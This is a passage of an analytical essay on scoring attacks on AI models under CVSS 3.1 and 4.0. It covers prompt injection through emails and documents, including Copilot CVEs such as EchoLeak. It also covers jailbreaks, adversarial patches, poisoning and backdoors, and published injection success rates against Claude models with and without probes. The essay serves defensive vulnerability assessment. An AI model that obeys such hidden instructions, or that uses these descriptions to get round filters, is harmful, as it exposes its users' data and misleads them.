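| Attack Vector: Physical | 0.915 | 4.6 |
| Attack Complexity: High | 2.221 | 5.9 |
| Privileges Required: Low | 2.835 | 6.5 |
| Privileges Required: High | 1.235 | 4.9 |
| User Interaction: Required | 2.835 | 6.5 |

The baseline falls in the High band, and every one of these changes moves it to Medium.

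### Attack vector: a hosted model and a road sign

A query to a hosted model has an Attack Vector value of Network because the service accepts input from anyone on the internet who can reach it.

Suppose someone sticks a patch on a road sign and a car's camera system misreads the sign. None of the four Attack Vector values fits well. Under FIRST's version 4.0 definitions, Physical requires the attacker to "physically touch or manipulate the vulnerable system", but this attacker touches only the sign. Local covers attackers who can read, write or execute on the system, or who trick a user into an action such as opening a file. Network and Adjacent describe systems that receive data through a protocol stack, but a camera takes in light.

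FIRST scores remote attacks higher because more people could carry them out. By that reasoning, Network seems too high, since the person with the patch has to travel to the sign. But Physical seems too low. One of FIRST's examples of a physical attack is a cold boot attack, in which the attacker needs access to the victim's own machine to get its encryption keys, whereas one patch can affect every car that passes. Adjacent is probably the best of the four values, since it covers close-range attacks over Bluetooth. Adjacent gives a score of 6.5 and Physical gives 4.6, and an analyst could choose either without clearly misreading the standard.

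The attacker may have designed the patch at home by querying a copy of the model. That preparation shouldn't affect the value, because FIRST tells analysts to rate exploitability relative to the vulnerable system, which here is the one in the car rather than the copy.

Poisoned documents raise a different problem, which also affects ordinary software. CVSS version 3 moved malicious files from Network to Local, according to the threat intelligence company Flashpoint. A malicious PDF that takes over a PDF reader counts as a Local attack even if the attacker emailed it from another country, because the attack relies on a user opening the file and doesn't go through the network layer. If analysts apply the same rule to AI assistants, they would score a hidden instruction as Local when an assistant on the user's laptop reads it in a downloaded file, and as Network when a hosted assistant reads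 it in an incoming email.

### Privileges: chat accounts and training data

Version 4.0 nearly settles how to score Privileges Required for an ordinary chat account. FIRST says the metric doesn't cover how an attacker obtains credentials, such as by signing up for a free trial, and that self-service accounts generally don't count as a privilege requirement if attackers can grant themselves the privileges during the attack. A chatbot that anyone can join with an email address therefore gets None. A paid subscription probably does too, because the provider will sell one to almost anybody. For a company's internal assistant, Low is the natural value because the employer decides who gets an account.

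FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1* has no such rule about self-service accounts. An analyst using it could reasonably treat a free account as "basic user capabilities" and choose Low, which lowers the baseline score by a full point.

Write access to training data is harder to score, partly because it can take several forms. If a developer trains on pages crawled from the web, anyone who can publish a page can add to the data, so Privileges Required is None. If the developer trains on users' ratings of answers, the value again depends on whether having an account counts as a privilege. If the data is in the developer's own storage, the attacker needs granted rights, so the value is Low, or High if those rights include administrative control.

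FIRST says to assess privileges relative to the vulnerable system, so the Privileges Required value depends on which system the analyst treats as vulnerable. An outside contractor who labels data may be able to change thousands of training examples without having any rights on the deployed model. If the analyst treats the deployed model as the vulnerable system, the value is None, and an attack by a trusted insider scores the same on this metric as one by a stranger. Treating the training pipeline as the vulnerable system and the deployed model as the subsequent system gives Low, which separates the two cases. The standard does not require this boundary, so the vector should come with a note explaining the choice.

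### User interaction: asking for a summary

Under CVSS version 3.1, User Interaction is Required if a user must first "take some action". Read literally, this applies when a user asks an assistant to summarise a poisoned document, because the attack can't happen until the user asks.

Interaction can be Passive even when the user does nothing unusual and somebody is bound to do the same thing sooner or later. Version 4.0 counts visiting a web page where an attacker has planted malicious content as Passive, for example. FIRST also gives an example closer to the assistant case, in which a user runs an application and the application calls a malicious program that someone has planted on the system. A person who asks a routine question, and whose assistant then fetches a poisoned email by itself, is in much the same position.

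If the user selects the poisoned document and asks about it, an analyst could defend rating user interaction as Active, which covers "specific, conscious interactions" with both the system and the attacker's payload. If an agent processes an inbox with nobody present, None seems right, although FIRST also counts a "user-initiated process" as participation, which might include a schedule the user set up.

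Microsoft has answered the question in different ways for its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Four of its CVE records concern attackers who disclose information by injecting commands or other special input. Under version 3.1, all four have Network for Attack Vector, None for Privileges Required and no loss of availability. They differ in the other metrics:

| CVE record | Attack Complexity | User Interaction | Scope | Confidentiality, integrity | Score |
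|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32711 | Low | None | Changed | High, Low | 9.3 |
| CVE-2026-26133 | Low | Required | Unchanged | High, Low | 7.1 |
| CVE-2026-26164 | Low | None | Unchanged | High, None | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-24299 | High | Required | Unchanged | High, None | 5.3 |

The first is EchoLeak. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's vector for it, which sets User Interaction to None. According to a social media post shown on Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, the attacker's email can sit unread until someone asks the assistant a routine question and its retrieval system pulls the email into context. By the reasoning above, asking that question is user interaction. Changing the metric to Required would lower the score from 9.3 (Critical) to 8.2 (High). Intruder also lists a second vector that scores 7.5, with unchanged scope and no integrity impact, but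 it also sets User Interaction to None.

Microsoft set user interaction to Required for CVE-2026-26133, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026). Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) links this flaw to hidden instructions in emails and files that manipulate Copilot's summaries. The security company Permiso describes such an attack, in which text added to an email made Copilot display a convincing "security alert" in its summary. A victim may also have to act on the false alert, which would justify Required whether or not the analyst counts asking for a summary as user interaction. So the two scores may be consistent, although their vectors alone don't show it.

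The scores of the remaining pair are harder to explain. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) and STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) give almost the same one-sentence description for the two flaws, and the impact values are identical. The scores differ by 2.2 points because the flaws have different values for Attack Complexity and User Interaction, and the descriptions explain neither difference. STAR Labs also shows that Microsoft rates the lower-scoring flaw Critical on its own severity scale, although the flaw's CVSS score is Medium.

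### Attack complexity: knowledge of the model

FIRST has redefined this metric several times, and CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity* compares the definitions. The first version rated an attack as High complexity if it depended on a race condition, an unusual configuration or a victim's help. Version 2 had a Medium value for conditions that were "somewhat specialized". Version 3 went back to two values, and version 4.0 kept two but narrowed what they cover.

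In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which change to an input will move the output most, while in a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs. Analysts assume that the attacker knows the target's general configuration, and both versions of CVSS exclude detailed knowledge of the vulnerable component from Attack Complexity. This works well for a model whose weights anyone can download, and needing the weights adds no complexity.

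The assumption is harder to justify for a model with private weights, because knowing a system's general configuration is far less than knowing billions of private numbers. Version 3.1 rates complexity High if the attacker must collect details such as "shared secrets", and version 4.0 does so if the attacker needs a secret specific to the target. Version 4.0 defines a secret as information that no amount of reconnaissance can reveal, which describes private weights fairly well. An attack that needs them should therefore be rated High.

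Many attackers don't need them. They can query the model, train a substitute on its outputs and design the attack against the substitute, as in the Proofpoint case. Under version 3.1, attack complexity is probably High, because the attacker must put measurable effort into preparation before expecting success. According to a footnote, the amount of effort doesn't matter, so an attack that takes an afternoon of queries gets the same value as one that takes six months. Under version 4.0, the value is Low unless the service has a built-in defence that the attacker must get around, because collecting outputs doesn't itself evade a defence or steal a secret.

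Attack Complexity is also hard to score when someone works for weeks to find a prompt or an adversarial patch that anyone else can then copy. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already identified the vulnerability, which suggests scoring the use of an attack, not its discovery. On that reading, a jailbreak prompt that works unchanged against every copy of a model gets Low. The case for High is better, at least under version 3.1, when an attack needs a fresh calculation for each target.

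### Attack complexity: evading defences

CVSS version 3.1 lists "advanced exploit mitigation techniques" as one of several reasons to rate attack complexity High. Version 4.0 focuses on defences. They count only if their main purpose is security, and FIRST says that an attacker who does nothing about them will always fail. Version 4.0 covers the number of attempts under attack requirements, not attack complexity.

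A model's refusal training is better treated as what failed in a jailbreak than as a defence that raises Attack Complexity. If it counted as such a defence, every jailbreak would score High, because every jailbreak gets past refusals, and the metric couldn't separate easy jailbreaks from hard ones. FIRST treats login checks similarly, by excluding authentication from Attack Complexity and covering it under Privileges Required. On this reading, a jailbreak starts at Low and moves to High if the attacker must also defeat a separate built-in defence, such as a filter that scans prompts for known attacks.

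A filter that one customer has added doesn't raise the base Attack Complexity, because FIRST accounts for target-specific defences in the environmental metrics. The same prompt injection can therefore have High complexity in a product that ships with a filter and Low complexity in one whose customers add their own.

Adversarial training falls between these cases. The developer adds it purely for security, which suggests High attack complexity. But it changes the same weights that the attack exploits, so the attacker has no separate obstacle to get around. Some altered inputs will still succeed without any special effort to defeat the training, so FIRST's statement that an unprepared attacker will always fail doesn't apply.

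The choice of attack complexity matters less under version 4.0. With the same impacts, the equivalent of the baseline scores 8.7, and High complexity lowers it to 8.2, which is still in the High band. Under version 3.1, High complexity lowers the score from 7.5 to 5.9, a drop about three times as large.

### Fifty-six attacks under four scoring systems

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested how well existing systems distinguish between attacks on language models. They scored 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven classes, under CVSS 3.1, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC. DREAD, which Microsoft developed, averages marks out of ten for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating multiplies a likelihood score by an impact score, drawing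 on 15 factors. Mansour Bahar and Wazan applied SSVC as a supplier would when deciding how soon to develop a fix.

Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI) scored every attack. The researchers averaged the scores and reviewed the reasoning, questioning a model when they thought its interpretation of a factor was wrong. The table summarizes their results. They use "model extraction" mostly to mean extracting training data or personal information, rather than copying a model.

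| Attack class (eight each) | Attack Complexity High | CVSS | DREAD | OWASP Risk Rating | SSVC "Immediate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreaks | 5 | 6.9–8.5 | 5.8–7.8 | 1.9–3.6 | 6 |
| Black-box jailbreaks | 1 | 5.4–8.2 | 6.6–7.8 | 3.0–3.8 | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 5 | 5.9–9.3 | 6.2–8.0 | 1.9–4.4 | 7 |
| Evasion | 3 | 5.9–7.5 | 6.2–7.6 | 2.0–3.5 | 7 |
| Model extraction | 5 | 6.8–8.6 | 6.2–8.0 | 3.4–3.8 | 8 |
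| Membership inference | 2 | 6.8–8.6 | 5.6–8.0 | 3.1–4.2 | 6 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 6 | 5.3–9.3 | 5.8–7.8 | 3.7–4.9 | 7 |

Attack Vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks. The exception was an attack that poisons the preference data used to train a model on human feedback. Privileges Required was None for 49 attacks and User Interaction was None for 50. Attack Complexity was the only exploitability metric that varied much, with 27 attacks at High and 29 at Low. The eight evasion attacks matched the baseline vector on every other metric, so the five with Low complexity scored 7.5 and the three with High complexity scored 5.9.

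Mansour Bahar and Wazan measured variation within each class. They used the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for DREAD and OWASP, and entropy, which is zero when all values are the same, for CVSS and SSVC. Most factors varied little. DREAD's damage mark, for example, had a coefficient below 10% in five of the seven classes. They concluded that the existing systems are inadequate for these attacks and that new ones should include success rates, impacts such as misinformation, and more levels for metrics like Attack Complexity. CVSS version 2 already had a Medium level for complexity.

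SSVC separated the attacks least. It put 47 in Immediate (its most urgent category), eight in Scheduled and one in Defer. A supplier that followed these results would have to treat most of the attacks as emergencies.

### Whether low variation means bad scores

Low variation in metric values is weak evidence that the metrics are inadequate. Flaws of one class in ordinary software also tend to share values, and FIRST expects them to. According to its guidance, for instance, Privileges Required is usually None for hard-coded passwords and for flaws that rely on tricking a user. If eight similar attacks get the same value, that value may be correct for all of them. To show that CVSS does worse on language models, the researchers would have needed a comparison group, such as eight SQL injection flaws and eight buffer overflows put through the same calculation, but they didn't include one.

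Some of the uniformity also comes from the choice of attacks. People normally reach a language model by sending it text over a network, so Network is the expected value. Attack Vector scores would have varied more if the sample had included attacks involving road signs, face-recognition glasses and medical scanners.

CVSS did separate the attacks to some extent across the whole sample. Scores ran from 5.3 to 9.3, with 22 attacks rated Medium, 32 High and two Critical. Scope was Changed for 34 attacks and Unchanged for 22, a split nearly as even as that of Attack Complexity. CVSS looks uninformative in the study because most of the differences were between classes.

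A bigger worry is that the researchers may have influenced the raters' scores. When GPT-4o found no effect on integrity in white-box jailbreaks, the researchers asked a leading question, whether the attacks target integrity "given that they involve manipulation of gradients and embeddings", and the model changed its answer. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical OWASP scores, the researchers asked for "distinct" evaluations, and it produced different ones. They shouldn't have asked for different scores, because the study measures variation.

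Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method on nine older CVEs that already had human scores. The models' CVSS vectors matched exactly in seven cases, but their SSVC values matched in only one. The researchers attribute the few differences mainly to changes since the original assessments, which may explain cases where attackers have lost interest in a flaw. The CVSS result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the CVEs date from 2014 to 2019 and the models may have seen their published vectors in training, whereas new attacks on language models had no published vectors.

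Averaging three models' scores helps only if their errors differ in direction. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested language models on a benchmark of 240 real vulnerability reports with vendor-validated CVSS vectors. It found that models tended to misjudge severity in consistent directions, and averaging doesn't remove errors that all the models share.

Some of the individual values are also hard to defend:

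- HotFlip, a white-box evasion attack that uses the model's internals to choose which letters to change, got Low complexity. An attack that imitates keyboard typing errors got High.
- An attack that inserts malicious vectors into a model's internal layers required no privileges, according to the raters. One that plants misleading documents for a model to retrieve required Low privileges, although an outsider could often do that.
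- Four of the 56 printed CVSS scores don't follow from their vectors. Two black-box jailbreaks have a printed score of 7.2, but the formula gives 5.8. A third has 5.4 and should have 3.7, and one white-box jailbreak has 7.1 and should have 7.5.

The first example matters most to the study's argument because Attack Complexity was the only exploitability metric that seemed to distinguish between attacks, and some of its variation may come from raters who didn't know how to apply it.

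No one appears to have repeated the study with human experts scoring the same attacks metric by metric. The closest expert-rated work is *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), which examines a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments. It scored 48 threats to the protocol under AIVSS, then used eight raters to test whether independent experts would reach the same severity bands. Even full agreement on bands wouldn't show that experts read the metrics in the same way, because raters can disagree about User Interaction or Attack Complexity and still reach the same band.

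*SkillVetBench* (2026) gives some evidence that scores can differ between classes of AI flaw. It covers flaws in agent skills, which are add-ons that give an AI agent new instructions and tools, and uses a language model as judge. Mean CVSS v4.0 scores ranged from 1.84 for data exposure to 4.54 for memory poisoning. Prompt injection averaged 3.57, about half the 7.1 mean for the eight prompt injection attacks that Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored. The two studies used different CVSS versions, and one scored add-ons while the other scored published attack methods, so neither average is a reliable guide to how severe prompt injection is in general.

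## Attacks that succeed only some of the time

CVSS lets an analyst record that an attack is unreliable, but not how unreliable it is. An attack that works half the time and one that works once in ten thousand tries can have the same vector and score.

### What the two versions allow for

Under version 3.1, a prompt injection that usually fails fits High Attack Complexity reasonably well, because FIRST reserves Low for attacks with repeatable success. The score for the online classifier from the previous section would drop from 7.5 to 5.9. Race conditions in ordinary software are already scored this way. For example, NVD analysts changed the Attack Complexity of CVE-2024-36304 from Low to High and gave "Race Condition identified" as the reason. For a local attack that needs low privileges and has three High impacts, that change lowers the score from 7.8 to 7.0.

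Version 4.0 covers repeated attempts under Attack Requirements instead. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), an attacker may have to launch an attack several times against one target if it depends on conditions outside the attacker's full control, and an attacker who does nothing about those conditions "may succeed only occasionally or not succeed at all".

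Present is therefore the natural value for an attack that works on some tries, since the attacker doesn't control which words a language model outputs. An analyst could still argue for None, which covers attacks on "all or most instances" of a flaw, because every copy of the model is vulnerable even though most tries fail. Choosing Present lowers the classifier's version 4.0 score from 8.7 to 8.2, the same drop that High complexity would cause.

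Version 3.1 also had an optional metric, Exploit Code Maturity, that graded reliability. It is High if the exploit code works in every situation, Functional if it works in most, and Proof-of-Concept if it doesn't work in all situations and may need substantial changes. The formula multiplies the base score by 1, 0.97 or 0.94, so the classifier would get 7.5, 7.3 or 7.1. However, the metric describes published code, and a flaw can have a better exploit that nobody has released. The metric that replaced it in version 4.0 covers only whether exploit code and attacks exist. EPSS doesn't measure reliability either, because it estimates whether attackers will try to exploit a flaw, not whether they will succeed.

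### Four reasons why a try may fail

Whether it is worth trying again depends on why the last try failed.

One reason is random sampling. A language model gives every possible next word a probability and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An attacker who keeps submitting the same malicious text can fail ten times and succeed on the eleventh. Of the four reasons, this is the closest to a race condition. Many image classifiers have no such randomness, so resubmitting a failed image gives the same result.

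Whether an attack succeeds can also depend on the input. An alteration may make a classifier misread one patient's scan but have no effect on the next patient's. This hardly matters if the attacker picks the scan, because they will pick one that works, but if the hospital picks it, the attack may fail for some patients no matter how often the attacker tries. CVSS has no metric for the share of inputs affected. Its Attack Requirements metric covers conditions of the vulnerable system, which don't obviously include the content of an input.

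Success rates also vary between deployments, since companies give the same model different tools, instructions and filters. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through the graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

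CVSS handles this kind of variation best. A scorer would assume the graphical interface when setting the base score, and a company that uses the model only for coding could lower the score with the environmental metrics.

Finally, the provider of a hosted model can change the model, its default settings or the filters around it while keeping the name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives an example of how much such changes matter. A new default in the developer interface switched on "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, during tests that were supposed to run without it. In one computer-use test, the attack success rate published for Claude Opus 5 without thinking was corrected from 0.39% to 3.57%, although the new test also differed in another way.

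The second example is a difference in which model answers. When a filter detects a request about cyberattacks or dangerous biology, the product may pass the request to an older model, though a customer would still see one product name. In one coding test, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests addressed to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time on the requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and never on the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

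CVSS base metrics are supposed to stay constant over time, but with a hosted model, a correct score can become wrong without anyone releasing a new version.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$P(n) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With a 1% chance per try, an attacker succeeds within 100 tries about 63% of the time and within 459 tries 99% of the time. This assumes that every target is equally vulnerable. Suppose half the targets are immune and the attack has a 2% chance per try against the other half. The average is still 1%, but the attacker succeeds against only about half of all targets, even after 459 tries. In the most extreme case, the attack always works on one target in 100 and never works on the rest.

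| Tries against each target | All targets fall at 1% per try | Half immune, half fall at 2% per try | One in 100 always falls, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% | 1.0% |
| 459 | 99.0% | 50.0% | 1.0% |

The first two cases are almost impossible to tell apart after ten tries and very different after 459. For a given average, variation between targets can only lower the chance of success over repeated tries, because further tries against an immune target are wasted. Applying the formula to a single-try average therefore tends to overestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

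Which column is worst depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who sends one malicious email to each of 1,000 AI assistants can expect about ten successes in each of the three cases, but someone who wants to get into one particular company's assistant would much prefer the first case.

Attack Requirements has only two values, so it can't separate these cases. It is Present for both of the first two, which score the same if their other metrics match. It would also be Present for an attack that succeeds half the time and for one that succeeds once in 10,000 tries. For a 99% chance of at least one success, an attacker would need seven tries with the former and 46,050 with the latter.

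In the third case, the attack works every time on some targets and never on others. If the vulnerable targets differ from the others in their configuration, FIRST's rule is to score the vulnerable configuration, which makes Attack Requirements None. The attack then gets the highest score of the three, even though it is the least useful against a randomly chosen target.

### Success rates in recent evaluations

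Some AI developers now publish how often prompt injection attacks succeed within a given number of attempts. Most of the figures below come from tests by Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public competitions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for the oldest model. The July figures are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the September figures from the Fable 5.1 card.

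| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 3.1% | – | 20.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 0.5% | – | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 0.2% | – | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (September 2026) | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – |

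These rates rise much more slowly than the formula predicts for equally vulnerable targets. At a 4.7% success rate per attempt, an attacker targeting Opus 4.5 should succeed within 100 attempts about 99% of the time, but the measured rate is 63%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a 3.1% success rate per attempt should give 38% within 15 attempts, but the measured rate is 20%. Some of the test situations must be much harder to attack than others.

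In one of Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a computer. It succeeded in 15 of the 2,800 attempts, or 0.54%. All 15 successes were in a single scenario, where the rate was 7.5%, so the average describes none of the 14 scenarios well. If the successes had been spread at random over equally vulnerable scenarios, the attacker would have broken about nine of the 14. The other 13 scenarios aren't necessarily immune, because 200 failures are also quite likely if the true rate is a fraction of a percent.

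Opus 5 also appears in the table twice, and its attack success rate within 15 attempts more than doubled between July and September. By September, Gray Swan's benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the tests had been expanded to include the handover to older models. The increase therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 itself got worse.

The attacker's skill matters even more than the choice of scenarios. Gray Swan's tool Shade learns to attack models automatically, and in 2026 Gray Swan trained a stronger version. Anthropic published results for both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The last column shows results with Anthropic's "probes" added, which inspect incoming content for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios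 with at least one success.

| Model (with thinking) | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% with the earlier attacker to 90.93% with the stronger one. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but less safe against the stronger one. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistic because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used for the test. That is a fair objection to treating 90.93% as the real-world risk, but it also applies to the earlier attacker, whose result is not more realistic just because it is lower.

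These results complicate Mansour Bahar and Wazan's proposal to add success rates to vulnerability scores. A single rate wouldn't distinguish between the columns of the arithmetic table. A useful entry would need at least the success rate for one try, the rate for many tries, and the share of targets ever compromised. These figures could change as attackers improve, so they would fit better among the threat metrics, which are meant to change, than among the base metrics. OWASP's AIVSS takes a simpler approach by including a factor for non-determinism.

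### The comparison with unreliable software exploits

Defenders of CVSS can reply that ordinary exploits are unreliable too. In a memory-corruption attack, the attacker overwrites part of a program's memory to take control of it, and often has to guess where its code or data is stored. A wrong guess may crash the program. Security teams still patch these flaws without asking for a success rate, because they assume an attacker will keep guessing until one is right.

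Under FIRST's conventions, analysts score a reasonable worst case, which can include repeated attacks. If each successful attack leaks only a little memory but repeated attacks eventually bring the service down, the loss of availability is High. By the same reasoning, analysts should score a prompt injection that works 1% of the time by what happens when it succeeds.

This reply is convincing when attempts are easy, unlimited and unmonitored. A script can send 459 prompts to a chatbot with little effort. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can practise on a private copy and send the target only the prompts that worked. Prompt injection may even suit a persistent attacker better than memory corruption, because a failed memory corruption attempt can cause a crash that alerts someone, while an assistant that ignores a hidden instruction just produces its usual summary.

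This reasoning is much less convincing when the attacker gets only one try. Someone who walks up to a staffed border gate wearing glasses designed to fool its face recognition can't try 459 times. If the glasses work 1% of the time, the relevant success rate is 1%. For other physical attacks, the number of tries depends on the target. Someone who puts a patch on a road sign to harm a particular driver gets one try each time that driver passes, but someone who doesn't care who crashes gets a try with every car.

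Rate limits also restrict how often an attacker can try. If a face-recognition lock switches to a passcode after five failures, an attacker with a 1% chance per try succeeds 4.9% of the time. If a service allows five tries a day, the 459 tries would take three months. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows about default rate limits, but the limits still apply to an attacker who knows about them.

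Detection can matter more than either. Suppose that each failed try has a probability $d$ of alerting someone who then stops the attacker for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1 - p)\,d}$$

When $p$ is 1%, this is about 50% if $d$ is also 1% and about 17% if $d$ is 5%, so in the second case the attacker usually fails even with unlimited attempts.

Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than reality because real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is reasonable for an attack on one company's assistant. It is weaker for text hidden in a public web page, since Anthropic also warns that a single page can compromise any agent that reads it. The attacker then gets thousands of tries without attacking the same target twice.

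The comparison with software is also misleading when some of a model's inputs are more vulnerable than others. Every copy of a program with a memory-corruption flaw contains the same faulty code, so a persistent attacker can reasonably expect to break most copies eventually. If half of a model's inputs are immune, repeated attempts can't raise the attacker's success rate across inputs above 50%.

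The worst-case convention therefore gives sensible scores for public chatbots and for models that anyone can download. It can greatly overstate the danger for locks, border gates and closely monitored systems, and the base metrics give an analyst almost no way to show the difference.

### What counts as fixed

A CVE record for ordinary software usually lists the releases that contain the flaw, and users treat the next release as fixed. PyTorch 2.6.0, for example, fixed a flaw that let a model file run commands. Developers of language models often can't remove a flaw completely. They train the model to resist more attacks or add a filter, which lowers the attack success rate but not to zero.

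CVSS version 3.1 has an optional metric for fixes called Remediation Level. Its values are Unavailable, Workaround, Temporary Fix and Official Fix, and FIRST defines the last as "a complete vendor solution". An official filter that permanently stops four out of five attacks doesn't fit any of these values, because it is neither temporary nor complete. Version 4.0 dropped the metric.

The value of a partial fix depends on the attacker. Against the stronger version of Shade, Anthropic's probes cut the success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios. If the rates were the same in every scenario, an attacker who wanted a 99% chance of success would need 23 tries instead of two. The probes would make a single try about a fifth as likely to succeed, but would make almost no difference to an attacker with 200 tries. Against the earlier attacker, the same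 probes cut the success rate from 2.68% to 0.39% and the number of scenarios broken within 200 tries from 27 to 11.

CVSS scores would barely reflect this. An analyst might say that an attack with a 90.93% success rate works in "most instances" and set Attack Requirements to None, then change it to Present once the probes cut the rate to 18.21%. In the classifier example, that change lowers the score by half a point. If the developer later cut the rate from 18% to 0.1%, which would protect users far more, the score would stay the same.

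A measured success rate of zero does not prove that a fix is complete. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but also that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic allowed ten attempts per scenario, or 1,290 in total. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.23%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with 100 tries would have about a 21% chance of succeeding at least once.

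In September, Anthropic again found no successful attacks on Opus 5 with its full safeguards, this time in 110 scenarios. One attack succeeded on Claude Fable 5, after the product had passed the request to Opus 4.8. The attacks had been developed against an older model, so the results don't show what someone could do by developing attacks directly against the new safeguards.

Low success rates are also hard to compare. In one coding test of Sonnet 5 without thinking, attacks succeeded in 0.15% of attempts without probes and 0.20% with them. The difference is about four successes in 8,000 attempts, too few to show whether the probes helped or did harm.

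Handing some requests to older models also makes it harder to name a fixed version. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in the browser without safeguards, 29 attacks succeeded, 20 of them on responses from Opus 4.8. A record that listed Opus 4.8 as affected and Fable 5.1 as fixed would mislead customers who chose Fable 5.1 but sometimes got answers from Opus 4.8.

To describe a partial fix accurately, a vendor would have to publish the attack's success rate before and after the fix, the number of tries allowed, the number of scenarios in which the attack still succeeds, and the attacker used in the test. It would also have to give the test's date and settings, since either can change the result. A CNA can put this in a CVE record's free-text description, but patching software reads the list of affected versions instead.

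## What confidentiality, integrity and availability mean for a wrong output

A base score also depends on what the attacker achieves, which CVSS divides into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. FIRST wrote the definitions with stored data and running services in mind, and it takes some interpretation to apply them to a model that gives a bad answer. In version 3.1, FIRST defines the values as follows, and None means no loss:

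| Metric | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The attacker obtains everything the component holds, or a part whose disclosure has a direct, serious impact, such as an administrator's password | The attacker obtains some restricted information but can't choose what, or the amount or kind is limited |
| Integrity | The attacker can change everything the component protects, or a part where the change has a direct, serious consequence. A "complete loss of protection" also qualifies | The attacker can change data but doesn't control the consequence, or can change only a limited amount |
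| Availability | The attacker can shut users out completely, or partly but with a direct, serious consequence | The service slows down or has interruptions, but the attacker can't shut users out completely |

A service that promptly returns false answers is still available, but it has lost integrity, which covers the "trustworthiness and veracity of information". Analysts count only what the attacker gains through the flaw, not access the attacker already had.

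### Six attacks on a model

Version 3.1 weights the three metrics equally. With the online classifier's exploitability values from earlier sections, a single High impact gives a score of 7.5 and a single Low impact gives 5.3, whichever metric it falls under.

| Attack | Metric affected | Defensible values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Confidentiality | High or None | 7.5 or 0 |
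| Membership inference | Confidentiality | Low or High | 5.3 or 7.5 |
| Evasion | Integrity | Low or High | 5.3 or 7.5 |
| Poisoning | Integrity | Low or High | 5.3 or 7.5 |
| Jailbreak that yields harmful text | Possibly none | None | 0 |
| Input that exhausts computing resources | Availability | Low or High | 5.3 or 7.5 |

In model extraction, the attacker never reads the weights but builds a copy from the answers the service normally gives. An analyst who looks at each query separately therefore finds no disclosure. A High confidentiality rating makes more sense if the developer keeps the weights secret, because a working copy gives the attacker most of what the secrecy was protecting. Unless the scope changes, a loss of confidentiality alone can't score above 7.5. The cost of training the model doesn't raise the score, since FIRST leaves monetary losses outside CVSS.

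Membership inference usually reveals one fact about one record, which fits a Low confidentiality impact. But if a model was trained only on data from people treated for addiction, confirming that someone is in that data reveals something very damaging about them. A High rating is then reasonable, although FIRST's wording for Low refers to serious loss to the component, not the person.

Poisoning is the closest of the six to an ordinary loss of integrity, because the attacker changes the developer's stored data and, through training, the model's weights. The integrity impact should be High for a backdoor if the attacker controls both the trigger and the result, and Low for poisoned data that makes a model slightly less accurate in ways the attacker can't predict.

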